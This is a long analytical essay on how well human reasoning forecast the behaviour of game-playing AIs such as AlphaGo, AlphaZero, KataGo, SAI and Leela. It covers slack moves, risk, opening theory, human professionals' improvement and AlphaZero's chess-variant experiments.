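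In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, Gelly and Silver (2011) called it surprising that the bare result had worked better than the score, which carries more information. They gave the explanation above, that using the bare result encourages risky moves when behind and calm moves when ahead. They noted that expert players also reduce uncertainty once they think they are winning. Silver later led the research on AlphaGo.

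Ordinary players had noticed this too. In May 2010, a contributor to the forum thread *Playing computers finally good for your game?* complained that Monte Carlo programs would turn a 7.5-point lead into a 1.5-point win, yet played very strongly when the game was close. Others said the programs played crazy moves when behind.

One of them, flOvermind, argued with invented numbers that the crazy moves were a mistake. Suppose a program is behind and can try a trick that works 30% of the time. It could instead play solidly, with a 90% chance of cutting its deficit to half a point and a 10% chance of ending up 5 points behind. If the opponent later makes a one-point mistake 40% of the time and a five-point mistake 5% of the time, solid play wins 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 36.5% of the time. This is a good objection to the programs' estimates but not to their objective, because a program that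 predicted the opponent's mistakes correctly would choose solid play for its higher chance of winning.

### AlphaGo's slack moves

In January 2016, six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol, Silver and colleagues published a paper that described winning games as AlphaGo's goal. Anyone who knew the earlier programs could therefore have expected slack moves, which give up points for no visible reason.

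Many commentators still took them for mistakes. Irpan (2016), who posted notes after each game, reported that in the second game commentators criticised a late move that gave up points. He thought AlphaGo had accepted a small, certain loss to avoid the chance of a bigger one. His notes are good evidence that this explanation was available during the match, but he knew little about Go and was reporting the commentary second-hand.

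According to the American Go E-Journal, the professionals commenting on the second game could not tell who was leading, while DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident from the midway point. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* mentions an expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37.

After the same game, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suggested that Lee's chances might have been shrinking steadily on boards that looked even. He reasoned that a human who is winning usually has a visible lead in territory, but AlphaGo had no reason to build one. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added that the loss at least partly invalidated the post. His explanation is plausible, but the evidence that AlphaGo was ahead all along comes from its own estimates.

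A clearer case came in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by half a point. It had led by 10 to 15 points early on, according to Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*. Hassabis explained afterwards that the program maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin of victory.

A slack move does not necessarily make the win safer. When almost any sensible move wins 99.9% of the time, good and wasteful moves have nearly the same win probability, so small errors in the estimates can decide which one the program plays. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason for AlphaGo's poor endgame moves. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, from about May 2017, lightvector, who later wrote KataGo, made the similar point that programs sometimes give up points for no gain, without having worked out the rest of the game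 to check that they can spare them.

The Go program Zen lost games because it overrated its position in one part of the board and gave away points elsewhere, until the misjudged part decided the result. Another contributor thought this had also happened in Zen's loss to the top professional Park Junghwan. Lightvector agreed that this was a danger but thought programmers should fix the misjudgements, since a program that judged the board accurately would keep the points it needed.

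In its fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo answered move 78 wrongly, and when its estimated chance of winning fell several moves later, it began playing moves that even beginners could see were bad. Irpan's preferred explanation was that the search favoured moves that would win if the opponent blundered, even when no professional would make that blunder. He had seen the same behaviour in a noughts-and-crosses program he wrote. When it faced two threats, it blocked neither and put two of its own marks in a row, because it could win only if the opponent missed a turn.

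Irpan warned that this was guesswork. If he was right, AlphaGo's objective led it to gamble, and it chose hopeless gambles because it modeled its opponent poorly. In 2010, the forum contributor had made much the same complaint about weaker programs.

### Won positions in chess

A chess win has no margin of victory, but it can be quick or slow. Designers can make a program prefer quick wins by discounting, which multiplies the value of a win by a number slightly below 1 for every move it takes. With a factor of 0.99, mate on d8 in the queen endgame is worth 0.99, and the slower win that starts with the queen's move to d1 is worth about 0.98.

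DeepMind trained AlphaZero without discounting, and Tomašev and colleagues saw two odd results of this in their experiments on chess variants. One variant counts stalemate as a win for the player who gives it, so moving the queen to c7 in the endgame above would be as good as mate on d8. AlphaZero won 37.2% of its decisive games in this variant by stalemate, but the researchers say this figure is inflated because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given mate.

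In another variant, players may capture their own pieces. AlphaZero sometimes captured its own queen, mostly for no purpose in positions it was already winning. Self-captures made up 0.7% of all moves, and about 1% of those took the queen, or roughly one move in 14,000.

When many moves look almost certain to win, the network's probability for each move largely decides which one AlphaZero's search prefers. Training had given the network little reason to lower that probability for a wasteful move that still won. This probably explains why AlphaZero played such moves, which would seem like taunting if a human played them.

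A forecaster can infer from the lack of discounting that AlphaZero may win slowly or make pointless moves along the way, but not which pointless moves it will choose. The lack of discounting also gives no reason to call these moves cautious, since giving up a queen does not make a win safer.

### Changing the objective

If the objective causes slack play, rewarding points should reduce it. But Morandin and colleagues thought that training a program on the final score alone would be unstable, because one point can decide who wins. Lightvector wrote in the 2017 thread that maximising wins had worked far better than maximising any measure of expected points anyone had tried.

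Two years later, his program KataGo combined the two. Its search gives a win +1 and a loss −1 and adds a bonus for the score:

c · (2/π) · arctan((s − s₀)/b)

Here s is the final margin, s₀ is the margin the network expects when the search begins, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much points matter. The bonus levels off at c for huge wins and at −c for huge losses, so KataGo gains little by trying to win by 100 points instead of 50. Because s₀ changes during the game, an extra point still has some value when KataGo is far ahead.

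In the earlier example, if c = 0.5, b = 19 and the expected margin is 6 points, the safe move is worth 0.94 for the result and −0.09 for the score, a total of 0.85. The greedy move is worth 0.88 for the result and 0.08 for the score, a total of 0.96, so KataGo would play it despite the slightly higher chance of losing. With c below about 0.17, KataGo would play the safe move. Unlike AlphaGo's objective, KataGo's therefore rewards collecting more points in a won game.

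SAI, the program built by Morandin and colleagues, takes another route. Its network predicts how the chance of winning would change if the player received x extra points:

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

where α is the expected lead, including komi, and β measures how certain that lead is. Suppose β is 0.6, and one move leads to an expected win by 10 points and another to a win by 15. With no extra points the chances of winning are 99.8% and 99.99%, which a search can hardly tell apart. If the program imagines that it must give the opponent 10 points, they become 50% and 95%.

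SAI's search can average the chance of winning over a range of such imagined handicaps. Its settings run from using only the real score, as AlphaGo does, to always treating the current position as even and playing for every point. The researchers started about a third of the training games from the middle of an earlier game and changed komi to make the position even, to teach the network about different margins.

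On a 9 by 9 board, SAI could aim for high scores, and it made fewer poor moves than Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero. It also recovered from severe disadvantages against weak opponents. SAI's network and training also differed from Leela Zero's, so the comparison between them does not isolate the effect of the objective. In a more direct test on 7 by 7 boards, the researchers changed the imagined handicap used in the search. As the deduction predicts, a larger handicap made SAI more likely to find the best move in positions it was already winning.

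### Contempt and draws

Chess programs face a different choice, between a likely draw and a risky attempt to win. A draw is worth half a win, so a certain draw has the same value as an even chance of winning or losing, and the objective favors neither caution nor risk. But against a weaker opponent, the attempt to win is worth more.

Leela Chess Zero's contempt setting allows for this by adjusting the chances of a win, draw and loss for a weaker opponent. Here is an example with invented numbers:

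| Move | Win, draw, loss against an equal | Expected score | Win, draw, loss against a weaker player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5%, 92%, 3% | 0.51 | 8%, 91%, 1% | 0.535 |
| Sharp | 25%, 45%, 30% | 0.475 | 45%, 40%, 15% | 0.65 |

Leela plays the quiet move without contempt and the sharp move with it, because contempt makes it assume a weaker opponent. The values of a win, draw and loss stay the same. If the opponent is actually just as strong, choosing the sharp move lowers Leela's expected score.

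*GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) describes this attitude to risk in games that Leela starts without a knight. Leela often sacrifices a couple of pawns as well, accepting an even worse position to keep chances of winning. In one game, Leela's pawns cramped the opponent, who wanted to free his position by giving back the extra piece for a pawn. Leela castled rather than allow this, because restricting the opponent's pieces mattered more than regaining material. Navara, a grandmaster, prepared for such play by exchanging queens and keeping positions quiet, and won his match.

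### Risk, material and danger

People use "risk" to mean at least three things in these games: uncertainty about the result, giving up material, and entering positions that look dangerous. The objective determines only a program's attitude to the first. The fifth game between AlphaGo and Lee shows how much the three can differ.

Fan Hui, a former opponent of AlphaGo, wrote the commentary *Game 5* (Fan, 2016) with access to AlphaGo's estimates of its chance of winning. He reports that at move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that let a whole group of its stones die. Fan thought AlphaGo had probably missed a chance to finish the game, so the exchange may have been a mistake, but AlphaGo's estimate barely changed. The estimate had been 56% at move 26, and it was above 70% by move 68, after AlphaGo had used the dead stones to gain territory at the bottom of the board.

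A few moves later AlphaGo attacked stones that Lee had placed inside its territory. Fan wrote that a human would have needed "immense courage" to play moves 76 and 78, since White would be in deep trouble if Black's stones survived there. AlphaGo was ahead by its own estimate. A forecaster who took "calm when ahead" to mean avoiding fights would therefore have been wrong, because an attack can be the safest way to keep a lead. This attack still carried some risk. Lee retreated, but in the line AlphaGo preferred for Black, the attack probably would not have killed all of Black's stones, and the outcome would have stayed uncertain.

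When AlphaGo played a solid move at 100, Fan took it as a sign that the program was very optimistic, and it did estimate its chance of winning at about 85%. Irpan noticed commentators making similar inferences throughout the game, taking aggressive moves to mean that AlphaGo was behind and slack moves to mean that it was ahead. He thought there was some correlation but no clear rule, and moves 76 and 78 support his view.

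How risky a sacrifice is for the program depends partly on how much of the line it has calculated. In the puzzle with the bishop on g5, giving up the queen looks reckless to someone who has not seen how exposed Black's king will be, but it carries little risk for a player who has calculated the whole line.

Many sacrifices have outcomes that no program can fully calculate. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes an exchange in which AlphaGo strengthened White's stones to improve its own prospects elsewhere on the board. Players usually avoid such exchanges because they mean "a definite price for uncertain profit". The profit was uncertain for AlphaGo too. But if its estimates are accurate, a sacrifice it estimates to have a 60% chance of winning is no riskier than a quiet move with the same estimate.

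The estimates may be less accurate in the strange positions that sacrifices produce. Bill Spight, a contributor to the 2017 thread, proposed checking such estimates by having a program assess positions from professional games after, say, move 100 and comparing its win probabilities with the results. The same method would work for sacrifices. A program should win about 60% of the positions it rates at 60%, whether or not it has just given up material. If it won clearly fewer after sacrifices, the people who call those moves risky would be right.

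## Openings and style

Kasparov (2018) wrote in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that the "conventional wisdom" was that machines would approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring, with most games ending in draws. AlphaZero surprised him with an open, dynamic style that he thought resembled his own.

Kasparov doesn't name anyone who expected dry play, and he wrote after seeing the games, so we can't tell how many experts did. The expectation of draws is better documented. Lasker and Capablanca warned about draws in the 1920s, although they had human masters in mind.

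### Mostly draws, but not dry

In the 100-game match Kasparov discussed, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues describe a separate 1,000-game match in which it won 155, lost 6 and drew the other 839. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero performed about 100 points better than Stockfish in the first match and about 50 points better in the second.

The forecast was right about draws, which made up 72% and 84% of the games even though one side was clearly stronger. Tomašev and colleagues also found that when AlphaZero played itself, giving it a minute per move instead of a second led to more draws and lowered White's average score from 51.8% to 50.8%.

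Human chess knowledge was a worse guide to AlphaZero's style than to its openings. Kasparov thought AlphaZero favored active pieces over material, and it chose positions that looked risky and aggressive to him. Sadler, who had studied thousands of its games, said that its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king" and that it kept them as mobile as possible while restricting the opponent's. The long-term sacrifices described earlier and the early push of a side pawn in the Anti-Moscow Gambit are part of the same style.

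Exciting games attract more attention than quiet ones. DeepMind released 210 of AlphaZero's chess games against Stockfish and, separately, Sadler's top 20. Anyone who looked only at the 20 would get a misleading picture, because AlphaZero drew most of its games. But Sadler had seen far more games than these, and he reported the same style across a wide range of openings. He also thought AlphaZero was at its best in positions with no solution to calculate, where older engines tended to drift. The forecast had predicted dry manoeuvring in those positions.

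### Why people expected dry play

Kasparov's explanation is that programs usually reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers. Stockfish's programmers could easily assign a value to an extra pawn, but a lasting initiative is much harder to value. People who had watched such engines for twenty years were extrapolating from a way of writing programs that AlphaZero's designers had abandoned.

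The engines' openings were even weaker evidence of what a machine would choose for itself. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* (2006) notes that development teams commonly included a specialist who prepared the engine's book of opening moves.

People's ideas of how machines play had also changed before. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue patiently built up a positional advantage and denied Kasparov any counterplay. Gobet and Sala (2019) recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* that such strong, quiet play from a machine astonished Kasparov and other grandmasters, and that Kasparov accused IBM of cheating. By 2018, people were surprised instead that the best machine did not play more quietly.

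Nobody could have deduced from the rules and the objective alone whether AlphaZero's style would be dry or adventurous. If chess is a draw, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent, just as d8 and d1 both win in the queen endgame, so perfect players could differ in style. AlphaZero also learned by playing copies of itself that made mistakes, so its training rewarded moves that led those copies into mistakes, which may favour active play. Kasparov's stronger claim, that AlphaZero's style "reflects the truth" because the program taught itself, is therefore doubtful. AlphaZero also lost six games to Stockfish, which is another reason to doubt it.

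### The Berlin Defence

Human judgement did better on the Berlin Defence, one of the driest openings in chess. Both sides advance the king's pawn two squares and bring out a knight. White then moves a bishop to b5, and Black brings out the other knight to attack White's pawn. One well-known continuation leads quickly to an endgame in which Black can no longer castle.

Vladimir Kramnik recalls, in the paper by Tomašev and colleagues, that engines of the 1990s rated the Berlin endgame as about a one-pawn advantage for White, which is usually enough to win. Kramnik thought Black's only real problems were the king's position and the difficulty of connecting the rooks. He says playing the opening required trusting instinct and human assessment. He used it successfully in his 2000 match against Kasparov and became world champion. Modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as equal.

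Kramnik gave this account twenty years later, in a paper he co-wrote, but the match is evidence from the time that he trusted the position. It is only one case, and we remember it because he was right. Other players must have trusted their instincts against the engines and been wrong.

AlphaZero came to like the Berlin too. Tomašev and colleagues measured how widely its network spreads its probabilities over the possible moves, before any search. If the network gives each move a probability p, the effective number of candidate moves is

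m = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The effective number of candidate moves, m, is 3 when three moves are equally likely, but only about 1.4 when two moves have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The published totals for the ten moves by each side after the first imply an average of about 3.3 candidates per turn when White starts with the king's pawn and 4.4 when White starts with a knight on f3. This difference multiplies at every turn, so the knight opening has over 300 times as many plausible sequences. One reason for the gap is that the network strongly prefers the Berlin as Black's answer to the king's pawn.

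In that line Black castles on the eighth move, so it does not reach the endgame that Kramnik defended. AlphaZero's preference therefore supports his choice of opening more than his assessment of the endgame. The line is also known for equal, drawish positions. As Black against an equally strong opponent, AlphaZero often played for the kind of game that conventional wisdom had predicted.

AlphaZero also played other chess openings that people trusted. Its most probable first move is the queen's pawn, at 38%. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that it settled on the first moves people usually play, in roughly the same proportions. AlphaZero's fast games also supported people's doubts about the King's Gambit, in which White offers a pawn on the second move. Black had a substantial advantage in the games that started from this opening.

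Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, said that AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory. The king seemed to human players to be in danger there, but the program stayed in control.

### The early 3-3 invasion

AlphaGo's play contradicted what Go professionals believed about invading a corner. Players often begin with a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges. The opponent can invade underneath it, at the 3-3 point, and take the corner. In the textbook sequence, the invader gets a small, safe territory, and the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. The wall helps in later fights and in surrounding territory, an effect Go players call influence.

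Professionals considered this a bad trade early in the game, when White still had most of the board in which to use the wall. Baker and Fan explain that AlphaGo changed the sequence by leaving out two of the usual exchanges, or four stones. This makes Black's corner less secure, but it also gives White less influence. Black can wait to make the stones safe, either by escaping along the side or by completing the textbook sequence, because if White prevents one, Black can do the other.

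So professionals may have been right about the textbook sequence but wrong about the invasion. They had judged the two together, and a player who assumed the invasion had to continue in the usual way had no reason to reconsider it.

In the AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), the Go professional Michael Redmond counted AlphaGo's early invasions. AlphaGo invaded early in only 2 of the 60 games of the Master series, which it played online against human professionals. Redmond said even this was shocking, because professionals took it as common knowledge that invading so early was bad. A later version made about 40 early invasions in 50 games against itself.

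Those 40 invasions came from fewer than 40 games, since one game had three. AlphaGo also played both sides, so the rate was about 0.4 invasions per player per game, compared with about 0.03 in the Master series. A forecaster who had studied all 60 Master games would have known that AlphaGo sometimes invaded but would have expected it to do so rarely.

### The second line and the Magic Sword

According to a Go proverb, playing on the fourth line from the edge brings influence, playing on the third brings territory, and playing on the second brings "only defeat". In one game AlphaGo played six stones along the second line. This gained it about four points of territory and kept White's stones separated, but made White stronger on the outside. AlphaGo then reduced White's influence from above and below until it had a winning advantage.

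Baker and Fan call this game one of AlphaGo's most surprising. Most players would have rejected the line at once because of the proverb, but AlphaGo judged the whole position. The game does not refute the proverb, which, like a table of piece values, describes what usually happens.

The Magic Sword is a family of complicated corner sequences. Usually one player gets the corner and the other gets the side. AlphaGo often preferred a version in which White takes territory but gives up access to the outside, leaving Black with a powerful wall. White then approaches the wall, which can become a target if Black does not reinforce it. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, soon won a tournament game with this version.

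In both this sequence and the 3-3 invasion, AlphaGo accepted less influence than professionals thought a player needed. But in another of Baker and Fan's examples, White holds three corners while AlphaGo has little secure territory and relies on influence across the whole board, so the first two cases don't show that people generally overvalued influence. These examples were also exceptions. AlphaGo had learned from human games, and Baker and Fan say it usually played the standard corner sequences.

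### How much of human opening theory survived

On the last day of 2016, Ke Jie wrote on social media that the programs had shown humans to be "all wrong". *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) quotes this message and a milder verdict from David Silver, who said in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero had understood all the Go knowledge people had accumulated over thousands of years and had then chosen to go beyond it. If Silver was right, much of human theory was sound, since a program that never saw a human game rediscovered it.

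Beheim's history of Go openings is closer to Silver's view. It covers 118,348 games people played from 1600 to 2024 and focuses on the first two moves. If mirror images and rotations count as the same, players have tried only 256 combinations, and eight of them account for 90% of the games. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018 but was soon changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Moves three to five followed the same pattern, and no new family of openings appeared. Beheim also compared the first 50 moves of sampled games and found no new clusters after 2016.

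These methods can miss some changes, because the 3-3 invasion usually comes after the second move and a new corner sequence may change only a few of the first 50 moves. Beheim also left out games in which programs played, so his data show directly only that people who study with programs have kept the old families of openings. But if the programs had rated those openings poorly, professionals would have had good reason to drop them.

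Modern human theory came closer to AlphaGo's play than older theory did. Beheim thinks AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 and totally alien to those of feudal Japan, whose favourite openings have since almost disappeared. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites a study that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero and found that people's moves increasingly matched the program's over that time. The match has improved steeply since 2017, presumably because players have been copying such programs, but copying cannot explain the earlier rise. In 2015 a forecaster could reasonably have expected strong programs to play more like modern professionals than like historical ones, but would have found it much harder to say which modern beliefs were wrong.

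Agreement among professionals was a poor guide to a move's strength, because they learn from one another. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the century, criticised an eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record. It soon vanished from professional play. If professionals avoid a move because a leading player criticised it, their agreement is not a set of independent judgments.

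### Measuring the professionals' mistakes

Choi and colleagues estimated how much professionals were losing in the opening by comparing the first 30 moves of 25,033 games, played between 2015 and 2019, with Leela Zero's choices. Before February 2017, when a superhuman program first became publicly available, the average professional move reduced the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's move. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so the losses added up to about 37 points per player, though the opponent was losing about as much.

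After the release, the average loss fell by 0.76 points, or nearly a third. Players made fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and the worst mistake in a game shrank by 4 to 7 points. Professionals in China and South Korea, where interest in the programs was greatest, improved by 0.2 to 0.3 points more than those in Japan. Evidence from players without access also suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes research on Korean professionals in the army, who could not use the programs and did not improve significantly.

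The improvement was greatest in the first 30 moves and became smaller as Choi and colleagues included later ones. They offer two explanations. Human theory may have been weakest in the opening, where players had too many possibilities to calculate and relied on rules of thumb. Openings are also the easiest part of the game to learn from a program, because similar positions recur. The size of the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

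In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 by how much worse each was than KataGo's choice. Quality hardly rose for 66 years and then improved quickly after 2016. By KataGo's estimate, professionals in 2015 played the opening little better than those in 1950, although people's moves had been drifting towards the program's for centuries.

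The researchers also marked the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, within the first 60 moves. Allowing for the player and the stage of the game, their figures imply the following differences in quality, in percentage points of win probability:

| Period | Familiar moves | First new move of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 (baseline) | −0.61 |
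| After | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Before 2016, professionals lost about 0.6 points more when they left known sequences than when they followed them, so it was sensible to be cautious about new moves. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.1 points. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players were just repeating moves memorised from a program. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from programs' games to the record, dating them just before the programs arrived, so that a move copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

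These tests are better at ruling out memorised games than memorised corner sequences, because a player can memorise AlphaGo's 3-3 invasion and use it when the whole-board position is new. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, and leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement.

### Leaving the board unsettled

The programs' style in Go also differs from people's in a way that no single corner sequence shows. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much different parts of a board depend on one another in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They added a stone at random, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed, and repeated this several times. Two areas are strongly linked if they are close to each other and their forecasts tend to change together. Link strength also depends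 on the size of contested areas and how much room groups of stones have.

The researchers define tension as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths between areas of the board. If two areas have a link of strength w, the tension is w. For two such pairs with no links between them, the tension is still w, but for four areas that all have links of strength w to each other, it is 3w. High tension therefore means that a player cannot settle one part of the board without affecting several others.

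Professionals have played with higher tension since 2016 than they did between 2000 and 2015, and Leela Zero plays with slightly higher tension still around the middle of the game. Among human players, tension falls from beginners to experts because beginners constantly fight at close quarters, so general improvement does not explain the rise among professionals.

The paper's title credits AI with the change, but the timing fits only partly. Tension was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007, started rising after 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early Monte Carlo programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them. Professionals may have begun to change their style for other reasons. If so, someone extending the trend in 2015 would have predicted the direction correctly.

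Professionals still play differently from the programs in some respects. They now play slightly closer to the previous move than they used to and touch enemy stones more often, while programs in computer tournaments play further away and touch them less.

Settling positions early may have been good advice for human players, even though it poorly predicted how a much stronger player would behave. In balanced games, people's error rate rises steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while the tournament programs' error rate stays low.

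## A test by changing the rules: nine chess variants

People have played chess and Go for centuries, so it is hard to tell how much of a correct forecast came from reasoning and how much from watching strong human players. Changing the rules removes most of that experience. Tomašev and colleagues, including Kramnik, changed the rules of chess in nine ways and trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each. No other study of either game comes as close to testing prediction, although nobody wrote down predictions for it.

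Some of the variants already existed. Stalemate was a win in shatranj, an early form of chess, and hobbyists knew some of the others under names such as Wren's Game. But nobody had studied any of the nine intensively, so a forecaster had to rely mainly on the rules and on knowledge of ordinary chess.

### Ten programs and 110,000 games

The nine variants are those in the earlier table of piece values. Three remove moves: No-castling, No-castling (10) and Pawn one square. Five add moves: Torpedo and Semi-torpedo, which give pawns extra double steps, and Pawn-back, Pawn-sideways and Self-capture. Stalemate=win changes only the result of a stalemate.

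The researchers trained one program for each variant and another for classical chess, all for a million steps with the same settings, so that only the rules differed. Each program then played itself 10,000 times at about a second a move and 1,000 times at about a minute a move. AlphaZero tends to play the same game from the same position, so the researchers drew each side's first ten moves at random, favouring those the search had visited most.

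The table uses the game counts reported by Tomašev and colleagues. Its last column estimates how many moves the network rates as plausible at a typical turn in the opening, using the measure *m* from the discussion of the Berlin Defence.

| Variant | Decisive games, 1 second | Decisive games, 1 minute | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Plausible opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
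| Torpedo | 28.1% | 10.6% | 56.8% | 54.0% | 4.0 |
| Semi-torpedo | 19.0% | 3.6% | 53.6% | 50.9% | 4.9 |
| No-castling | 15.6% | 3.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% | 4.0 |
| Stalemate=win | 13.9% | 2.9% | 53.0% | 51.1% | 4.3 |
| Self-capture | 12.2% | 1.9% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 4.0 |
| Pawn-sideways | 11.9% | 2.0% | 52.8% | 50.5% | 5.5 |
| Classical | 11.8% | 2.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 4.2 |
| Pawn one square | 11.1% | 1.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
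| No-castling (10) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% | 4.0 |
| Pawn-back | 8.4% | 1.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 5.0 |

With more thinking time, every variant had more draws and White's score moved closer to 50%. One would expect both results if all of the variants, like classical chess, are draws with perfect play.

### Where the direction followed from the rules

A faster pawn needs fewer moves to cross the board and become a queen. Torpedo should therefore produce more wins than classical chess, with Semi-torpedo in between, and the results matched this prediction at both playing speeds. The argument is not a proof, because faster pawns also help the defender. In one standard opening, for example, Semi-torpedo's extra double step lets Black equalise at once. More mobile pawns also don't always produce more wins, since Pawn-back had fewer wins than classical chess and Pawn-sideways had about the same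 number.

Slower pawns should slow attacks and so lead to more draws. Pawn one square did have more draws than classical chess, but only by 0.7 percentage points in the fast games and 0.9 in the slow ones. To see whether such differences could be luck, the researchers first treated every combination of win, draw and loss rates as equally likely, then updated on the games. They found a 94% probability at each speed that Pawn one square really draws more.

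They also expected slower variants to offer more plausible openings, and this effect was large. Pawn one square has fewer legal moves than classical chess, yet its network gives seven plausible moves at a typical turn, compared with four in classical chess. Over ten moves by each side, that makes about 32,000 times as many plausible sequences.

We can prove part of the forecast for Stalemate=win. If White can force checkmate under the normal rules, the same plan works under the new ones, because none of its lines ends in stalemate. So every forced win remains, and some draws become wins. With two knights against a bare king, for example, stalemate normally gives the defender a draw but now loses the game. The proof does not establish how often strong players would reach such endings.

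Kramnik writes that he had expected more decisive games and a higher winning percentage for White, and was surprised to find the share of decisive games "roughly equal" to that of classical chess. He was right about both directions but wrong about the size of the change, which a forecast of direction alone doesn't cover. Draws fell from 8,820 to 8,606 in the fast games and from 979 to 971 in the slow ones, and White's score rose slightly. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiments, gives these changes as 2.4% and 0.8% fewer draws. The slow result is uncertain, with an 87% probability that the draw rate really is lower. Kramnik attributes the small effect to defenders usually being able to steer away from the endings where the new rule matters.

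### Where plausible arguments conflicted

Banning castling could plausibly have led to more attacks or to more caution. The games suggest that it led to more attacks. The share of decisive games rose by about a third in the fast games and by half in the slow ones. Kramnik found that both sides often attacked each other's king at the same time, and that exchanging queens often failed to calm the game.

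Kramnik may have predicted that banning castling would make chess more dynamic. In an interview with Shah (2019), *Vladimir Kramnik proposes an exciting chess variant!*, he said he had been convinced of this before consulting AlphaZero. He also recalls expecting White's advantage to grow, which it did. But he made both statements after seeing the games.

Kramnik did publish one forecast about human players before the first no-castling tournament. In *Kramnik And AlphaZero* (December 2019), he estimated that the share of decisive games in such tournaments would go "far beyond 50 percent". The next month, thirteen strong young Indian players with an average rating of 2457 tried the variant in Chennai, and 89% of their games were decisive (Shah, 2020, *The first ever no castling chess tournament results in 89 decisive games*).

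This is weak support, because Kramnik's complaint was about draws in slow games between elite players. ChessBase India's *The first ever no-castling tournament* describes a knock-out with five minutes per player plus three seconds a move, and a deciding game if a match was tied. Blitz between such players also produces many wins under normal rules, and there was no tournament under those rules for comparison. Viswanathan Anand later beat Kramnik 2½–1½ in a no-castling match (ChessBase, *A successful experiment the Anand vs Kramnik no castling match in Dortmund*), but four games are too few to test a percentage.

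AlphaZero drew 97% of its slow no-castling games. Its draw rates don't carry over to people, but the researchers suggest that the differences in draw rate between variants might.

The stated reasons for trying Pawn-back also contain two arguments. Players might advance pawns more readily if they could take them back, and the weaker side might use the retreat to repair its defences. Both happened. In one game Black pushed the pawn in front of its king to g5 to drive a bishop away, then moved it back to g6 to shelter the king again. Kramnik calls it counter-intuitive that a retreating move makes bolder play possible. Yet Pawn-back had the fewest decisive games of all, so someone who predicted "more aggressive chess" would have been right about the moves, but wrong if they also expected more wins.

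Self-capture can open a line for an attack, but it also gives a king in check new ways to escape. In one game White escaped a check by capturing its own pawn with the king, captured two more as the king walked up the board, and eventually drew. The two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out, since the variant had slightly more decisive games than classical chess at one playing speed and slightly fewer at the other.

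### Results nobody had stated

In No-castling (10), which bans castling for the first ten moves, 10.0% of games were decisive, compared with 11.8% in standard chess and 15.6% under a complete ban. An obvious forecast would have put the partial ban between the other two. Castling was valuable enough that AlphaZero played slow, closed positions until it became legal on the eleventh move, and then castled. This makes sense in hindsight, but the researchers tried the variant only to get players away from memorised openings.

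The researchers write that it was unclear at the outset how often AlphaZero would use the new moves. In the fast games:

- Sideways pawn moves appeared in 99.6% of Pawn-sideways games and made up 11.4% of all moves.
- Backward pawn moves appeared in 96.3% of Pawn-back games.
- Extra double steps appeared in 94% of Torpedo games and 88% of Semi-torpedo games, but made up only 2.4% and 1.2% of all moves.
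- Self-captures appeared in 52.5% of Self-capture games.

The new moves played most often did not always have the largest effect on results. Torpedo had by far the most decisive games, although its new move, the double step, was played much less often than the sideways step. One reason is that a double step can affect a game without anyone playing it. Kramnik noticed that both sides often arranged their pawns to prevent one.

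Sideways pawns changed the results of particular openings much more than the overall draw rate. In the Chigorin Defence, Black answers the advance of White's queen's pawn by advancing its own, then develops a knight to c6. From this opening, White won 197 of 1,000 fast games under classical rules and 720 with sideways pawns. Kramnik found the variant "alien", and even after studying the games he could not say clearly what each side should aim for.

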